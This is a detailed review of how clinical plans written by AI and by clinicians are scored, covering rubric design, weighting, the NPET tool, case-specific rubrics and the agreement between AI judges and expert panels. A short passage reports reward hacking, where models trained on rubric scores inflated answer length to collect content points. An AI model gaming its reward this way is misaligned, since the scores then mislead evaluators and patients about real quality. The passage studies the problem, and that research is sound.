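Designers usually begin by choosing the dimensions. In *A framework for human evaluation of large language models in healthcare*, Tam, Sivarajkumar and colleagues (2024) reviewed 142 studies and sorted the qualities that raters had scored into 17 dimensions. They grouped these under the five principles of their QUEST framework: quality, understanding, expression, safety and trust.

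QUEST, an early overview of the field, covers exam answers and patient leaflets as well as clinical decisions, so anyone who scores clinical plans has to adapt it. Feasibility can decide whether a plan works at all, but QUEST includes it only as a concept related to usefulness. Some of the dimensions also conflict. A comprehensive answer covers every critical aspect of the question, and a relevant one leaves out whatever is unnecessary. A plan that lists every conceivable test might therefore score well on comprehensiveness and badly on relevance, and a holistic score would hide the difference.

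The next step is to write anchors, which describe what earns each score. Without them, one rater may reserve a 5 for a perfect plan while another gives it to any plan that looks harmless. For a hypothetical patient with widespread psoriasis and coronary heart disease, a plan might score 5 on safety if it accounts for the heart disease, includes a check for interactions with the patient's heart drugs and specifies what to monitor. It might score 3 if it accounts for the heart disease but omits the monitoring, and 1 if it includes a treatment that the heart disease rules out.

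*Process-Oriented, Behaviorally Anchored Assessment of Clinical Reasoning in Large Language Models* describes an anchored scale that Agha, Jalil and colleagues (2026) are preparing for AI systems. They expect anchors to reduce subjectivity because raters match what they see to a description instead of forming an overall impression. Seven clinician-educators used an earlier version, made for human clinicians, to rate 41 simulated scenarios and reached a weighted kappa of 0.56, which is moderate agreement. Nobody rated the same scenarios without anchors, so we can't tell how much the anchors helped.

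Many rubrics use a list of yes-or-no criteria instead of scales, with points for each. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models*, set rules for the physicians who wrote 6,411 criteria for a Chinese-language test:

- Each criterion describes one behavior.
- The wording matches the certainty of the evidence, so "suggestive of" and "diagnostic of" are different answers.
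- No medical claim earns points twice in the same case.
- Weights reflect clinical importance and potential harm, not the length of the expected answer.
- Every criterion that states a medical claim has a source that others can look up.
- Physicians declare conflicts of interest and stay out of the final decision on any criterion where they have one.

*Are We Grading Properly?* (Dixit and Hosseini, 2026) tested what happens when criteria break the rule that each should cover only one behavior. It used HealthBench Professional, which has 525 conversations started by medical professionals and 1,135 physician-written criteria. If a criterion gives six points for mentioning at least one of three things, an answer that mentions one gets all six points. If the criterion is split into three worth two points each, the same answer gets two. Dixit and Hosseini split such criteria and had an AI grader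 mark the same answers again. In the affected conversations, scores fell by 8 to 16 points out of 100, depending on the model and the grader. Splitting criteria that required all of several things raised scores by about 19 points, because partial answers now earned some points.

The ranking of the six models did not change. The physicians may also have intended the original wording, since naming one antibiotic should earn full marks if any of three would do. Still, the experiment shows that the structure of a criterion acts as a hidden weight.

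Before scoring begins, raters practice on sample plans and discuss their differences, and the designers run a pilot. Goh and colleagues wrote each rubric with one member of the research team, two generalists and two specialists in the relevant field. These five revised the rubric over several rounds (a Delphi process), and the team then tested it on two pilot groups. Designers can check whether outside experts consider the items relevant, whether raters agree, and whether the scores distinguish plans that should differ.

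### How weights can reverse a ranking

Suppose the patient with psoriasis and heart disease must choose between two plans. Plan A is an injected drug that will probably clear most of the rash. It takes the heart disease into account but leaves out the monitoring. Plan B is ultraviolet light treatment at a clinic three times a week, with creams. It avoids drug interactions, but it will probably work less well, and the clinic is far away. The patient would rather not have injections but does not refuse them. The scores below are invented to show the arithmetic and are not treatment advice.

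| | Plan A | Plan B |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | 3 | 5 |
| Efficacy | 5 | 3 |
| Feasibility | 4 | 2 |
| Fit with the patient's wishes | 3 | 4 |
| Total with equal weights (25% each) | 3.75 | 3.50 |
| Total with safety at 40% and the rest at 20% | 3.60 | 3.80 |

Plan A wins when all four dimensions have equal weight. If the other three dimensions split the remaining weight equally, Plan B wins once safety counts for more than one third, as it does at 40%. Two evaluators could therefore agree on all eight scores and still recommend different plans because they weight safety differently.

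Even equal weights imply a view of how much safety matters relative to the other dimensions. Evaluators can report the totals under several plausible sets of weights. If the same plan scores highest under all of them, the choice of weights matters little. Otherwise, readers can see which weights favor which plan, and the patient's priorities may decide between them.

A dimension's influence on the total score also depends on how much its scores vary, not only on its stated weight. If every plan gets 4 or 5 for safety, safety can change the total by at most 0.4 points, even with a 40% weight. A dimension with a 20% weight and scores from 1 to 5 can change it by up to 0.8 points.

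A weighted total lets a strength in one dimension make up for a weakness in another. *ClinConsensus* (2026) contrasts this compensatory approach, which HealthBench uses, with its own, which requires an answer to reach a threshold. Zhao and colleagues apply a strict safety rule, giving an answer no points for a case if it contains any of the listed critical errors. If the psoriasis rubric required at least 4 for safety, Plan A would fail however well it cleared the skin. Such a rule makes sense for dangers that no benefit could justify, but one grading mistake can then wipe out an otherwise good score.

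### NPET and the meaning of "validated"

Abudari, Abu-abbas and colleagues (2025) followed most of these steps for nursing care plans in *Development and validation of the Nursing Process Evaluation Tool (NPET)*. NPET has 34 items in five domains: assessment, diagnosis, planning, implementation and evaluation. Twenty-three nursing experts from four Jordanian universities judged how relevant and clear each draft item was. The team revised or dropped items that fewer than 78% of the experts considered relevant, and merged some that overlapped. After a second round, an average of 88% of the experts approved each item.

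The same experts then practiced on a sample plan and rated 64 care plans written by eight AI systems for eight invented patients. They knew the plans came from AI systems but not which system wrote each plan. Each plan had five or eight raters, for a total of 368 evaluations. Raters scored every item from 1 (very poor or absent) to 4 (excellent).

Abudari and colleagues report high agreement between raters, with ICCs of 0.85 to 0.94 for the five domains. However, these figures probably measure how closely the items in a domain rise and fall together, because each ICC is identical to the domain's Cronbach's alpha, which measures this. The Spearman-Brown formula also suggests that the ICCs were calculated across items rather than raters. The assessment domain has a single-rater ICC of 0.50 and an average ICC of 0.92. From the single-rater ICC, the formula gives an average of 0.83 for five raters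 and 0.89 for eight, but 0.92 for 11, which is the number of items in the domain. Using the number of items also reproduces the published figures in the other four domains.

The domain ICCs therefore appear to measure agreement between items, so they are little help in judging whether two nurses would give a plan the same score. The ICC for the whole tool (0.85) does differ from its alpha (0.94), so it may reflect agreement between raters, but Abudari and colleagues don't report a single-rater figure.

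The average score was 3.23 out of 4. The eight systems averaged between 2.99 and 3.44, and the overall difference between them was not statistically significant (p = 0.144). They may have been about equally good, or the scale may have been too coarse to separate them. Including a plan with a deliberate, serious error would have helped test this, because a useful rubric should score it clearly lower. So far, the rubric is "validated" mainly in the sense that experts considered its items relevant and that scores on the items in each domain correlate.

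NPET is also an example of a rubric that weights its dimensions implicitly. Its total is the sum of all 34 items, so assessment, with 11 items, makes up 32% of the score, and implementation, with five, makes up 15%.

### General and case-specific rubrics

NPET is a general rubric, meaning raters use the same items for every patient. Designers can test a general rubric once and reuse it, and researchers can compare scores across cases, but the items have to be broad. In the AMIE study, raters scored ten features of management reasoning, such as monitoring and adjusting the plan, from poor to excellent. Liévin and colleagues report that typically about half of the comparisons between AMIE and a physician ended in a tie or lacked a rating, while AMIE won 47% and the physicians 7%. The ties could mean that the two were equally good or that the items were too broad to show a difference.

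A case-specific rubric lists what a good plan for one patient should contain. For a patient with a lung nodule, "appropriate follow-up" might become "arranges a biopsy or a scan and says who will check the result". The specific wording is easier to score, and it draws attention to omissions that a rater might miss in a well-written plan. But the scores are harder to interpret. In Goh and colleagues' trial, physicians with GPT-4 averaged 43.0% and those without it averaged 35.7%. The researchers interpret a higher score as a more comprehensive answer, but they set no cutoff for good care.

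HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, combines both kinds of criteria. It consists of 5,000 health conversations, according to *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025). Most of the conversations are synthetic, and *Medmarks* (2026) reports that 262 physicians from 60 countries wrote criteria for them. HealthBench also has 34 general criteria, checked by several physicians, for critical behaviors such as recognizing an emergency. An AI model grades the answers. Criteria can add or subtract points, and an answer's score is its total divided by the maximum possible. Many of the conversations are with patients and do not call for a full clinical plan, so HealthBench is more useful here as an example of the method than as evidence about plans.

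*Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) reused the criteria to grade 3,474 of Google's AI search summaries. Of the 41,180 criteria that applied, 35,028 were each specific to one conversation and 6,152 were shared across conversations. About 30% described content to avoid. The median summary had 12 criteria, but HealthBench Professional has about two per conversation, so the wording of one criterion can greatly affect a score.

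Physicians can disagree often even on a yes-or-no question. *Position: Medical AI Neglects Real Treatment Outcomes* (Kaul and Khurshid, 2026) tabulated 5,105 cases in which two physicians judged whether a HealthBench answer was factually accurate, and the two disagreed in 1,258 (25%). The physicians said yes 79% of the time. Two people answering at random at that rate would disagree in about 33% of cases, so kappa is only about 0.26. The question is broad because physicians have to check every statement in the answer.

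### A study of 1,646 case-specific rubrics

*Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation* (Shah, Hines and colleagues, 2026) examined how well such rubrics capture clinicians' preferences. The study tested Hyperscribe, Canvas Medical's AI system that listens to consultations and drafts updates to the patient's record. Of the 823 cases, 736 came from real consultations with 168 patients and 87 were invented.

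Two clinicians worked independently on each case. Each read the transcript and the patient's history, compared three to five notes from different versions of the system, and picked the best and the worst. The clinician then wrote a rubric, typically with five criteria, and gave each criterion a weight. An AI model scored the notes with this formula:

score = 100 × (w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₖsₖ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₖ)

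Here w is the weight of a criterion and s, between 0 and 1, is how fully the note meets it. Suppose three criteria have weights of 5, 3 and 2. A note that fully meets the first, half meets the second and misses the third scores (5 + 1.5 + 0) / 10, or 65%. All the weights are positive, so a dangerous statement doesn't lower the score unless one of the criteria covers it.

To validate each rubric, the AI scored the clinician's best and worst notes three times each. The rubric passed only if the lowest score for the best note was above the highest score for the worst. For example, scores of 78, 80 and 84 for the best note and 60, 65 and 79 for the worst would fail, because 79 is higher than 78. Of 5,797 rubrics, 3,060 (53%) passed, though the paper gives 3,108 elsewhere. The researchers used 1,646 of these, two for each case.

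A rubric could fail because it left out whatever made the clinician prefer one note, or because the notes were too similar. One reviewer described the difficulty as finding "a distinction without meaningful difference".

Passing is also limited evidence that a rubric measures quality. The clinicians picked the best and worst notes before they wrote the criteria, so they could build the rubric around features of those two notes. The AI's scores for the same note hardly changed between runs, so a rubric unrelated to quality could pass almost half the time by chance. Most of the accepted rubrics passed by a wide margin, though, with a median gap of about 83 points between the two notes. A harder test would use new notes that the clinician ranks only after finishing the rubric.

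The results were less encouraging when the researchers compared two clinicians' rubrics for the same case. For each of seven versions of Hyperscribe, they ranked ten notes per case with each rubric. The median Kendall's tau between the two rankings was 0.47 to 0.57 for the first four versions and 0.38 to 0.43 for the last three. Without ties, a tau of 0.40 means the two rubrics put 70% of the pairs of notes in the same order, compared with 50% expected by chance. Each rubric reproduced its own clinician's choice of the best and worst notes, but two clinicians often rewarded different things in the same case.

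Agreement probably declined partly because the notes got better. The median score rose from about 84% to 95%, and at least a quarter of the scores for the later versions were 100%. When nearly all the notes are good, small differences determine their ranking. But agreement was only moderate even for the earlier versions, whose scores were more spread out.

The researchers also had a language model write a rubric for each case. For the last three versions, the rankings from its rubrics agreed with the clinicians' rankings about as well as the clinicians' agreed with each other, with a tau of 0.42 to 0.46. Each of the model's rubrics cost about 2 cents, compared with $29.50 for a clinician's. Shah, Hines and colleagues note that two rubrics can produce the same ranking while emphasizing different clinical qualities, so this agreement does not show that the model's rubrics captured the qualities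 that mattered.

The rubrics scored clinical notes rather than treatment decisions, so a note that accurately records a bad plan can get full marks. The clinicians named the documentation of treatment plans as one of the hardest things to turn into criteria, so rubrics for the plans themselves might show even lower agreement. Canvas Medical funded the work and employed several of the researchers. The company had an interest in showing that its product had improved, but no obvious reason to report low agreement between clinicians.

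### What happens to bias

Rubrics can reduce some of the biases that affect holistic scores. A rater who distrusts AI can lower an overall mark without explaining why, but will find it harder to deny that a plan orders a particular blood test. Designers can also inspect and correct a written criterion. However, the three psychiatrists still disagreed after training with a detailed rubric, and the Hyperscribe study suggests that much of the disagreement shifts to which criteria to use and how to weight them.

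A bad criterion can affect every score. In Zhao and colleagues' benchmark, the criteria for matching evidence required an answer to name its source, usually a Chinese guideline or consensus statement, but the prompts did not ask for one. The ten models averaged 0.165 out of 1 on these criteria, compared with 0.366 on applying the evidence to the patient. Zhao and colleagues defend the requirement because a source lets a clinician check the advice, but they acknowledge that a model could reach the right conclusion and still lose the points. This loss comes from the rubric and shifts every rater's score, so adding raters would not reduce it.

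Rubrics can also leave things out. Dixit and Hosseini had five AI models look for faults in HealthBench Professional. By majority vote, they flagged 89% of the conversations as lacking a criterion for something the question called for, and 56% of the criteria as too rigid or grading the wrong thing. These figures are rough because the models agreed poorly about which criteria were faulty and no clinicians checked the results.

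Raters may not judge dimensions independently even when they score them separately. In NPET's evaluation domain, a single factor explained 75% of the variation in the five items. This could be a halo effect or a real connection between the items. To guard against halo effects, raters could score one dimension for all the plans before starting the next, or different raters could score different dimensions. With an AI grader, evaluators can send each criterion in a separate request, as *Does the Citation Matter?* did. None of these studies measured how much these precautions help.

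A dimension can hardly affect a ranking if every model scores near the maximum on it, however much weight it has. The ten models in Zhao and colleagues' study averaged 0.976 on safety because the critical errors on the list were rare, so their safety scores differed little. Harder criteria would spread the scores out, but might separate good plans by details that make no difference to patients.

### Longer answers and higher scores

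Most criteria award points for including something, so longer answers have more chances to earn them. To measure this, Zhao and colleagues asked two models for concise, ordinary and detailed answers to 406 cases. Scores rose by 0.058 on a 0-to-1 scale for every extra 1,000 characters. The detailed answers probably also included more useful content, so padding alone doesn't explain the increase.

The effect can grow when developers train a model to raise its rubric score. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), answers grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters during training. Longer answers met more of the criteria that rewarded content, but length had almost no relation to whether answers met the criteria about what to avoid. In a similar test on HealthBench, answers grew by about two thirds. Training on rubrics does not always lengthen answers, however. *Health-SCORE*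 (2026) also trained a model on health rubrics, and its average answer shrank from 683 to 364 tokens (word fragments).

Length matters particularly when researchers compare AI systems with busy doctors, who write less. Goh and colleagues raised this concern about their own trial. Doctors' higher scores after using AI may partly reflect more thorough writing, according to *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations*.

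HealthBench Professional corrects for length with a formula:

adjusted score = score − c × (length in characters − 2,000)

The constant c is 0.0000294 on a scale from 0 to 1, so each 1,000 characters beyond 2,000 lowers the score by about 2.9 points out of 100. *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026) reports that answers from KMed-31B, a medical language model, averaged about 4,400 characters, so it lost about 7 points. GPT-5.6-sol's answers averaged 3,100 characters, so it lost about 3. For another part of HealthBench, the same report uses a constant almost three times as large. The right correction depends on the rubric, so evaluators can't apply one rubric's correction to another.

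Developers can also tune a system to score well under a length penalty. *MDIA* (2026) instructed its multi-agent system to write 2,000 to 3,000 characters and to cut filler but keep doses, thresholds and warning signs. The average answer fell from 4,383 to 2,789 characters and the score improved. Doctors may well prefer the shorter answers, so the incentive could have been useful here. But in the paper's own data, answers below 2,000 characters had scored worst because they left out content the rubric required, so a length penalty works only if the rubric also penalizes omissions.

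### Opinion or evidence?

Mutisya, Gitau and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Evidence Hierarchies in Medical Language Benchmarks*, argue that HealthBench relies on expert opinion instead of strong clinical evidence, which can build regional biases and individual doctors' habits into the scores. The problem may be worst for poorer countries, where guidelines often differ and neglected tropical diseases matter more than HealthBench's coverage suggests. Mutisya and colleagues propose linking criteria to specific guideline versions and giving more weight to criteria with better evidence, as rated by the widely used GRADE system. *GAPS* (2025), a benchmark that generates its criteria from guidelines, adds that HealthBench does not explain why some criteria count more than others.

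These are reasonable concerns, but Mutisya and colleagues only proposed their approach and did not run an evaluation, as *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) points out. We therefore don't know whether it would change which AI systems score highest.

One reply is that physicians' criteria often rest on published guidance. Kaul and Khurshid found that about 86% of the criteria on clinical facts or decisions in HealthBench Professional had direct support in a guideline or similar document. The figure may be different for the original HealthBench, which the criticism targeted. Kaul and Khurshid also caution that physicians who write criteria may be deferring to documents instead of drawing on their full experience, since large studies suggest that doctors follow guidelines only 55% to 60% of the time in practice. Another possible explanation for that gap is that doctors know what the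 guidelines recommend but fail to do it when they are busy.

Zhao and colleagues' benchmark shows that criteria can be linked to sources. Its physicians tied every medical claim to a passage in a collection of about 40,000 documents, so the team can find the criteria to review when a guideline changes. But most of the guidelines are Chinese, and Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that answers based on equivalent international guidance may not have received credit. The links at least make these regional choices visible, though they don't remove them.

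Stronger evidence also does not determine how much a criterion should count. Trials might show that Plan A clears psoriasis better than Plan B, but not how many points clearer skin is worth to a patient who dislikes injections. If weights depended mainly on the quality of the evidence, the most-studied criteria would count most, and a sensible step such as calling the patient a week later might count for little because nobody has run a trial of it. It seems better to record the strength of the evidence and the importance of the criterion separately, so that critics can challenge either one.

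## AI judges compared with expert panels

Physicians wrote the criteria in HealthBench and the Hyperscribe study, but a language model applied them because there were too many answers for clinicians to score. Whether an AI judge can replace a panel depends on how often the two agree and whether the panel's scores are correct.

### How an AI judge works

An AI judge receives the patient's case, the plan and instructions for scoring. It returns a score, usually with a short reason. The instructions may ask for one overall score, a decision on each criterion of a rubric, or a choice between two plans. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 134 studies and found that nearly all used written instructions to guide the judge, which was most often an OpenAI model. Some researchers also combine several judges, and others fine-tune the judge by training it further on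 experts' scores.

To validate an AI judge, researchers have clinicians score some of the same answers, then compare the two sets of scores, as Bergamaschi and colleagues did for their guideline-based grader. Researchers measure agreement with the same statistics they use for human raters, and usually compare the result with how well clinicians agree with one another.

AI judges can agree very closely with clinicians on narrow tasks such as finding the recommendations in a text, which is much easier than deciding whether they are good. In *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026), GPT-5.1 extracted the diagnoses and the recommended next steps from AI answers. A clinician checked its work and found that at least 95% of the items it reported were correct and that it missed no more than 4%.

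### Ten dermatologists and Gemini 2.5 Pro

In *Divergent Realities*, Sengupta and Panda (2025) compared how an expert panel and an AI judge rated treatment plans. They wrote five dermatology cases with no single correct answer. One patient had psoriasis and heart disease and was hesitant about injections. Another had acne and hoped to conceive soon. A third had severe eczema and previous exposure to tuberculosis, a fourth had a blistering disease and osteoporosis, and the fifth had dark facial patches on skin that had reacted badly to an earlier procedure.

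Ten board-certified dermatologists in India and two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which reasons at length before it answers, each wrote a plan for every case, making 60 plans in total. To hide who wrote each plan, the researchers had GPT-4 rewrite them all in a similar style and length, and checked that no important clinical information had changed.

Each dermatologist scored every plan except their own on a scale of 0 to 10, for a total of 550 scores. They had to consider efficacy, safety, patient-centeredness, feasibility and overall appropriateness, but gave each plan one holistic score. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro then scored each plan once, with the same instructions.

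The panel gave the human plans an average of 7.62 and the AI plans 7.16. Gemini gave them 6.79 and 7.75. The averages for each author were:

| Author | Panel score | Panel rank | Gemini score | Gemini rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dermatologist A | 8.17 | 1 | 6.20 | 11 |
| Dermatologist B | 7.84 | 2 | 6.86 | 8 |
| Dermatologist C | 7.81 | 3 | 7.00 | 6 |
| Dermatologist D | 7.71 | 4 | 7.12 | 5 |
| Dermatologist E | 7.43 | 5 | 6.84 | 9 |
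| GPT-4o | 7.38 | 6 | 7.30 | 2 |
| Dermatologist F | 7.29 | 7 | 6.90 | 7 |
| Dermatologist G | 7.27 | 8 | 7.22 | 3 |
| Dermatologist H | 7.25 | 9 | 6.64 | 10 |
| Dermatologist I | 7.20 | 10 | 7.16 | 4 |
| o3 | 6.97 | 11 | 8.20 | 1 |
| Dermatologist J | 6.87 | 12 | 6.00 | 12 |

Sengupta and Panda describe the rankings as almost perfectly inverted. They conclude that a plan's quality depends on who evaluates it, and that humans and AI evaluate plans in fundamentally different ways.

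### How strong is the reversal?

Gemini's ranking was almost unrelated to the panel's. The published ranks give a rank correlation of about −0.19 for all twelve authors and −0.04 for the ten dermatologists, whereas a complete inversion would give −1. The estimate for the dermatologists is imprecise because, with ten people, the true correlation could be moderately positive or moderately negative.

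Dermatologist A fell ten places, o3 rose by the same number, and Dermatologist J came last in both rankings. The panel and Gemini seem to have disagreed even about what makes a human-written plan good, so a preference for human or AI authors cannot fully explain the difference between their rankings.

The reversal also depends heavily on o3. The panel scored GPT-4o's plans 0.10 points below the dermatologists' average in the table and o3's 0.51 below. Gemini scored GPT-4o's plans 0.51 above the dermatologists' average and o3's 1.41 above. A study with GPT-4o alone would have found that the panel had almost no preference between its plans and the dermatologists'.

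The panel's scores also contain a discrepancy. Every dermatologist's plans received 45 scores, so the ten averages in the table should average 7.62, but they average 7.48. The two AI models average 7.18, so on these figures the panel preferred the human plans by about 0.31 points instead of 0.46.

The statistical test adds little. Sengupta and Panda report p = 0.0313 for both the panel's preference and Gemini's, which matches a one-sided signed-rank test on the five case averages. If authorship made no difference, each case would be equally likely to favor either side, so the chance that all five favor the side the researchers predicted is 1/2⁵, or 0.03125. A one-sided test on five cases cannot produce a smaller p-value, however large the differences are. The two-sided value would be 0.0625, above the usual threshold of 0.05.

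A second analysis, which allowed for differences between cases and raters, found that the panel scored o3's plans lower than the dermatologists' plans (p = 0.012). This is better evidence, but it still comes from only five o3 plans.

Other features of the design make the scores hard to interpret:

- The holistic score hides the reasons for the disagreement. The panel may have marked o3 down for feasibility while Gemini rewarded it for efficacy, and both could have been right.
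- The dermatologists had instructions to assume no practical constraints, although feasibility was one of the criteria. Some may have ignored the instruction and others the criterion.
- They had already written their own plans for the same cases, which may have anchored their scores. They also knew the purpose of the study, so they may have been looking for AI plans.
- The paper reports an ICC of 0.561 for the panel without specifying whether it applies to one rater or to the average. If it applies to the average of ten, the ICC for one dermatologist is only about 0.11.
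- Gemini scored each plan once, so nobody knows how much its scores would change on a second run. Another AI judge might also have ranked the plans differently.

### Unfamiliar plans or a biased judge?

Sengupta and Panda suspect that the dermatologists penalized unfamiliar plans. Their explanation is that o3 drew on recent research and recommended new drugs or unconventional strategies that are not yet common in India, and that Gemini recognized the merit of these recommendations. The MYCIN raters also rejected some reasonable plans that differed from their own. But Sengupta and Panda do not compare the drugs in the plans or report the dermatologists' reasons, so their explanation remains a hypothesis. A low score may also be correct if a plan depends on a new drug that the patient cannot get.

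The other explanation is that Gemini favored plans typical of language models. GPT-4's rewriting made the style more uniform but was supposed to leave the clinical content unchanged. GPT-4o and o3 were explicitly prompted to give the dose, duration, route and frequency of every drug, and Gemini may have given more weight to that kind of detail than the dermatologists did. Language models also learn from much of the same text, so Gemini may make the same mistakes as o3. If so, its favorable ratings of o3's plans are not independent evidence that the plans were good.

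Both readings may be partly true, and the study cannot separate them because it had no reference standard. Researchers could check each plan for drugs that the patient should not take. They could also ask dermatologists in a country where the newer drugs are routine to score the plans. If those dermatologists liked o3's plans, unfamiliarity with the drugs would be the better explanation, but if they agreed with the Indian panel, Gemini's scores would be more suspect.

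### Larger comparisons

Later studies have compared AI judges with clinicians on far more answers, though few of these were full clinical plans. Buckley, Kanjee and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI*, collected 9,217 physician scores from earlier studies, including scores for the management cases from Goh and colleagues' trial. On those cases, two physicians' scores differed by at most a tenth of the maximum score 95% of the time. The best AI judge, Claude Opus 4.6, came that close to the physicians' score 84% of the time. The gap was smaller when measured by kappa, and the comparison included only five management cases.

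The AI judges also disagreed with one another. On a set of diagnostic cases, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored the answers 74% on average, the same as the physicians, but GPT-5 scored them 59% and Claude 57%. Claude was harsher than the physicians on a second set and more lenient on a third, so, as with expert panels, a standard correction would not work.

*ClinConsensus* is a Chinese test with 2,500 cases, each with 30 yes-or-no criteria. It covers treatment planning, medication and follow-up as well as diagnosis. Two groups of physicians, one of 90 and one of 45, independently applied the criteria to 11 AI systems' answers to 250 of the cases, which produced 82,500 matched decisions per group. AI judges applied the same criteria to the same answers.

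The measure of agreement was macro-F1. If a is the number of criteria that both sides mark as met, and b and c are the numbers that only one side or only the other marks as met, then

F1 = 2a / (2a + b + c)

The same calculation for "not met" gives a second F1, and macro-F1 is the average of the two. It equals 1 for perfect agreement and about 0.5 for coin tosses when half of the criteria are met. The two physician groups had an average macro-F1 of 0.772 with each other. The judges' figures were:

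| Judge | Agreement with group 1 | Agreement with group 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0.779 | 0.738 | 0.759 |
| Qwen3-8B, a small open model | 0.782 | 0.771 | 0.777 |
| Qwen3-8B trained on physicians' decisions | 0.844 | 0.808 | 0.826 |

The trained judge agreed with the physicians more closely than they agreed with each other, but this does not mean that it judges better than a physician. If every physician departs from the typical decision 13% of the time, at random, two physicians will agree about 77% of the time, while a judge that always makes the typical decision will agree with each of them 87% of the time. A judge can do this by learning what physicians usually decide, even if the usual decision is wrong. The test used answers from AI systems that were new to the judge, but the cases were apparently ones it had trained on, so agreement might be lower on new cases.

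GPT-5.1 was stricter than the physicians, marking 36.9% of the criteria as met, compared with 51.0% and 54.3% for the two physician groups. The choice of judge affected the AI systems' rankings less than their scores. GPT-5.1 and the trained judge had four of their top five systems in common. The physicians disagreed with each other most about answers that left something implicit, such as when to seek emergency care, how to follow up or which patients should avoid a drug, which are common gaps in clinical plans.

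AI judges do worse when they have to compare good answers without a rubric. In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*, 149 American physicians compared four AI systems' answers to questions in the physicians' own specialties, on five dimensions such as accuracy and clinical utility. Three of the systems then judged the same pairs of answers. Ranking four systems means ordering six pairs of systems, or 30 across the five dimensions. Gemini 3.1 Pro ordered 22 of the 30 as the physicians did (an average Kendall's tau of 0.467), Claude Opus 4.8 ordered 19 (0.267) and GPT-5.5 ordered 12 (−0.200). The three judges' combined rankings matched the physicians' on only 14 (−0.067). The judges generally agreed with the physicians on which system was best, but not on the order of the rest.

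The physicians' ranking is also a fairly weak standard. When two physicians compared the same pair of answers, their weighted kappa was between 0.23 and 0.38 on four dimensions and 0.09 on how easy the answers were to verify. They ranked OpenEvidence, a specialized tool, first, but its maker ran the survey, and only 1.2% of the physicians it contacted completed the evaluation.

Agreement can also vary between criteria within a single study. According to *AI Consilium* (2026), Williams and colleagues compared five AI judges with clinicians on eleven criteria, and even the best judge reproduced the clinicians' ratings on only some of them. *AI Consilium* therefore recommends validating a judge separately for each criterion. A judge that reliably detects missing facts may still be poor at assessing whether a treatment is appropriate.

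### Giving the judge a rubric

Rubric anchoring means basing an AI judge's score on written criteria instead of the judge's general knowledge. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), at Google Research, tested this with RubricsTree, a set of more than 100 yes-or-no criteria for advice from personal health assistants. For each question, a language model selects the relevant criteria, and the judge checks the answer against them. The ICC between the judge and a panel of six experts was 0.876, compared with 0.291 for an earlier Google method that scored answers on general principles. Kappa rose from 0.431 to 0.787 overall, and from 0.364 to 0.806 for advice and action plans.

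This is a large improvement, but only one of the six experts was an experienced physician. The questions came from users of health-tracking devices, so the answers were not plans for a doctor to carry out. The experts also apparently answered the same yes-or-no questions as the judge, since kappa measured agreement on individual criteria. Some of the improvement may have come from giving them both easier questions, and the experts might have agreed less with the judge if they had chosen their own criteria.

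Baek, Hur and Kim (2026), in *AI Rater Discrimination Depends on Scoring Protocol in Complex Clinical Decision-Making*, had AI judges score the same plans with and without a rubric. Four open-weight models wrote diabetes treatment plans for 16 invented patients, once from their own knowledge and once with reference documents based on guidelines. The same four models then scored all the plans on seven questions, from 0 to 100. Their average scores on three of the questions were:

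| Question | No rubric, without documents | No rubric, with documents | Rubric, without documents | Rubric, with documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does the plan account for other illnesses? | 68.2 | 79.8 | 56.1 | 76.5 |
| Does it deal with adverse effects? | 69.4 | 83.5 | 12.1 | 84.3 |
| Does it meet Korean reimbursement rules? | 68.3 | 85.1 | 6.5 | 47.5 |

Without a rubric, the judges' average score was between 74 and 78 on every question. With one, it was between 27 and 66, and the gap between the two kinds of plan was 1.76 to 5.10 times as large. The reimbursement question illustrates why, since judges without the Korean rules gave 68 points to plans that met almost none of the criteria.

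The comparison favors the rubric. The researchers based the rubric and the documents on the same sources and deliberately aligned them, so a model given the documents was in effect given much of the marking scheme. No clinician scored the plans, and we don't know whether a diabetes specialist would find the two kinds of plan so different. The rubric also spread out all the scores. On the question about other illnesses, the gap between the two kinds grew by a factor of 1.76, but the standard deviation grew by a factor of 1.48, so the judges separated the plans only slightly better. On adverse effects, the factors were 5.10 and 2.7, a clearer improvement.

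Other changes to the judges' instructions mattered less. Asking them to reason step by step or to combine three internal opinions changed no judge's average by more than 2.7 points. Telling them to be strict instead of lenient lowered scores by 1.3 to 3.5 points without a rubric and by 4.2 to 8.2 points with one. The choice of judge mattered much more, and its effect was unpredictable. Gemma-4 was the most generous of the four judges without a rubric, with an average of 84, and the harshest with one, at 39.

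Evaluators can compare an AI's answer with one written by a clinician instead of using a rubric. Soni and Demner-Fushman (2025), in *Automated Evaluation Can Distinguish the Good and Bad AI Responses*, used text-similarity formulas rather than AI judges to score 2,800 answers by 28 AI systems to patients' questions about their hospital stays. The best formula compared the meaning of each answer with that of a clinician's answer. Its ranking of the systems had a Kendall's tau of 0.56 with human ratings of whether the answers addressed the question, so it put about 78% of the pairs of systems in the same order. When the answers were compared with sentences from the patient's record instead, the same formula's correlation with the human ratings was negative.

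The choice of reference text therefore mattered at least as much as the formula. However, the raters were medical students, and the patients wanted explanations of past care, such as why a doctor had prescribed antibiotics. A clinical plan can take many acceptable forms, so similarity to one clinician's version would probably be a worse measure of quality for plans than for these explanations.

### Length, style and related models

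Li and colleagues list several biases of AI judges. A judge may prefer the first of two answers, a longer answer, fluent but weak reasoning, or an answer from a related model. They recommend showing the answers in random order, hiding their source, controlling for length, and repeating or combining judgments.

Physicians, like AI judges, seem to prefer longer answers. In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*, each of the four systems won more comparisons than it lost on accuracy and completeness when its answer was longer. The AI judges agreed with the physicians most on completeness, where both tended to prefer longer answers. If some of this preference is bias, it increases their agreement and makes the judges look better validated than they are.

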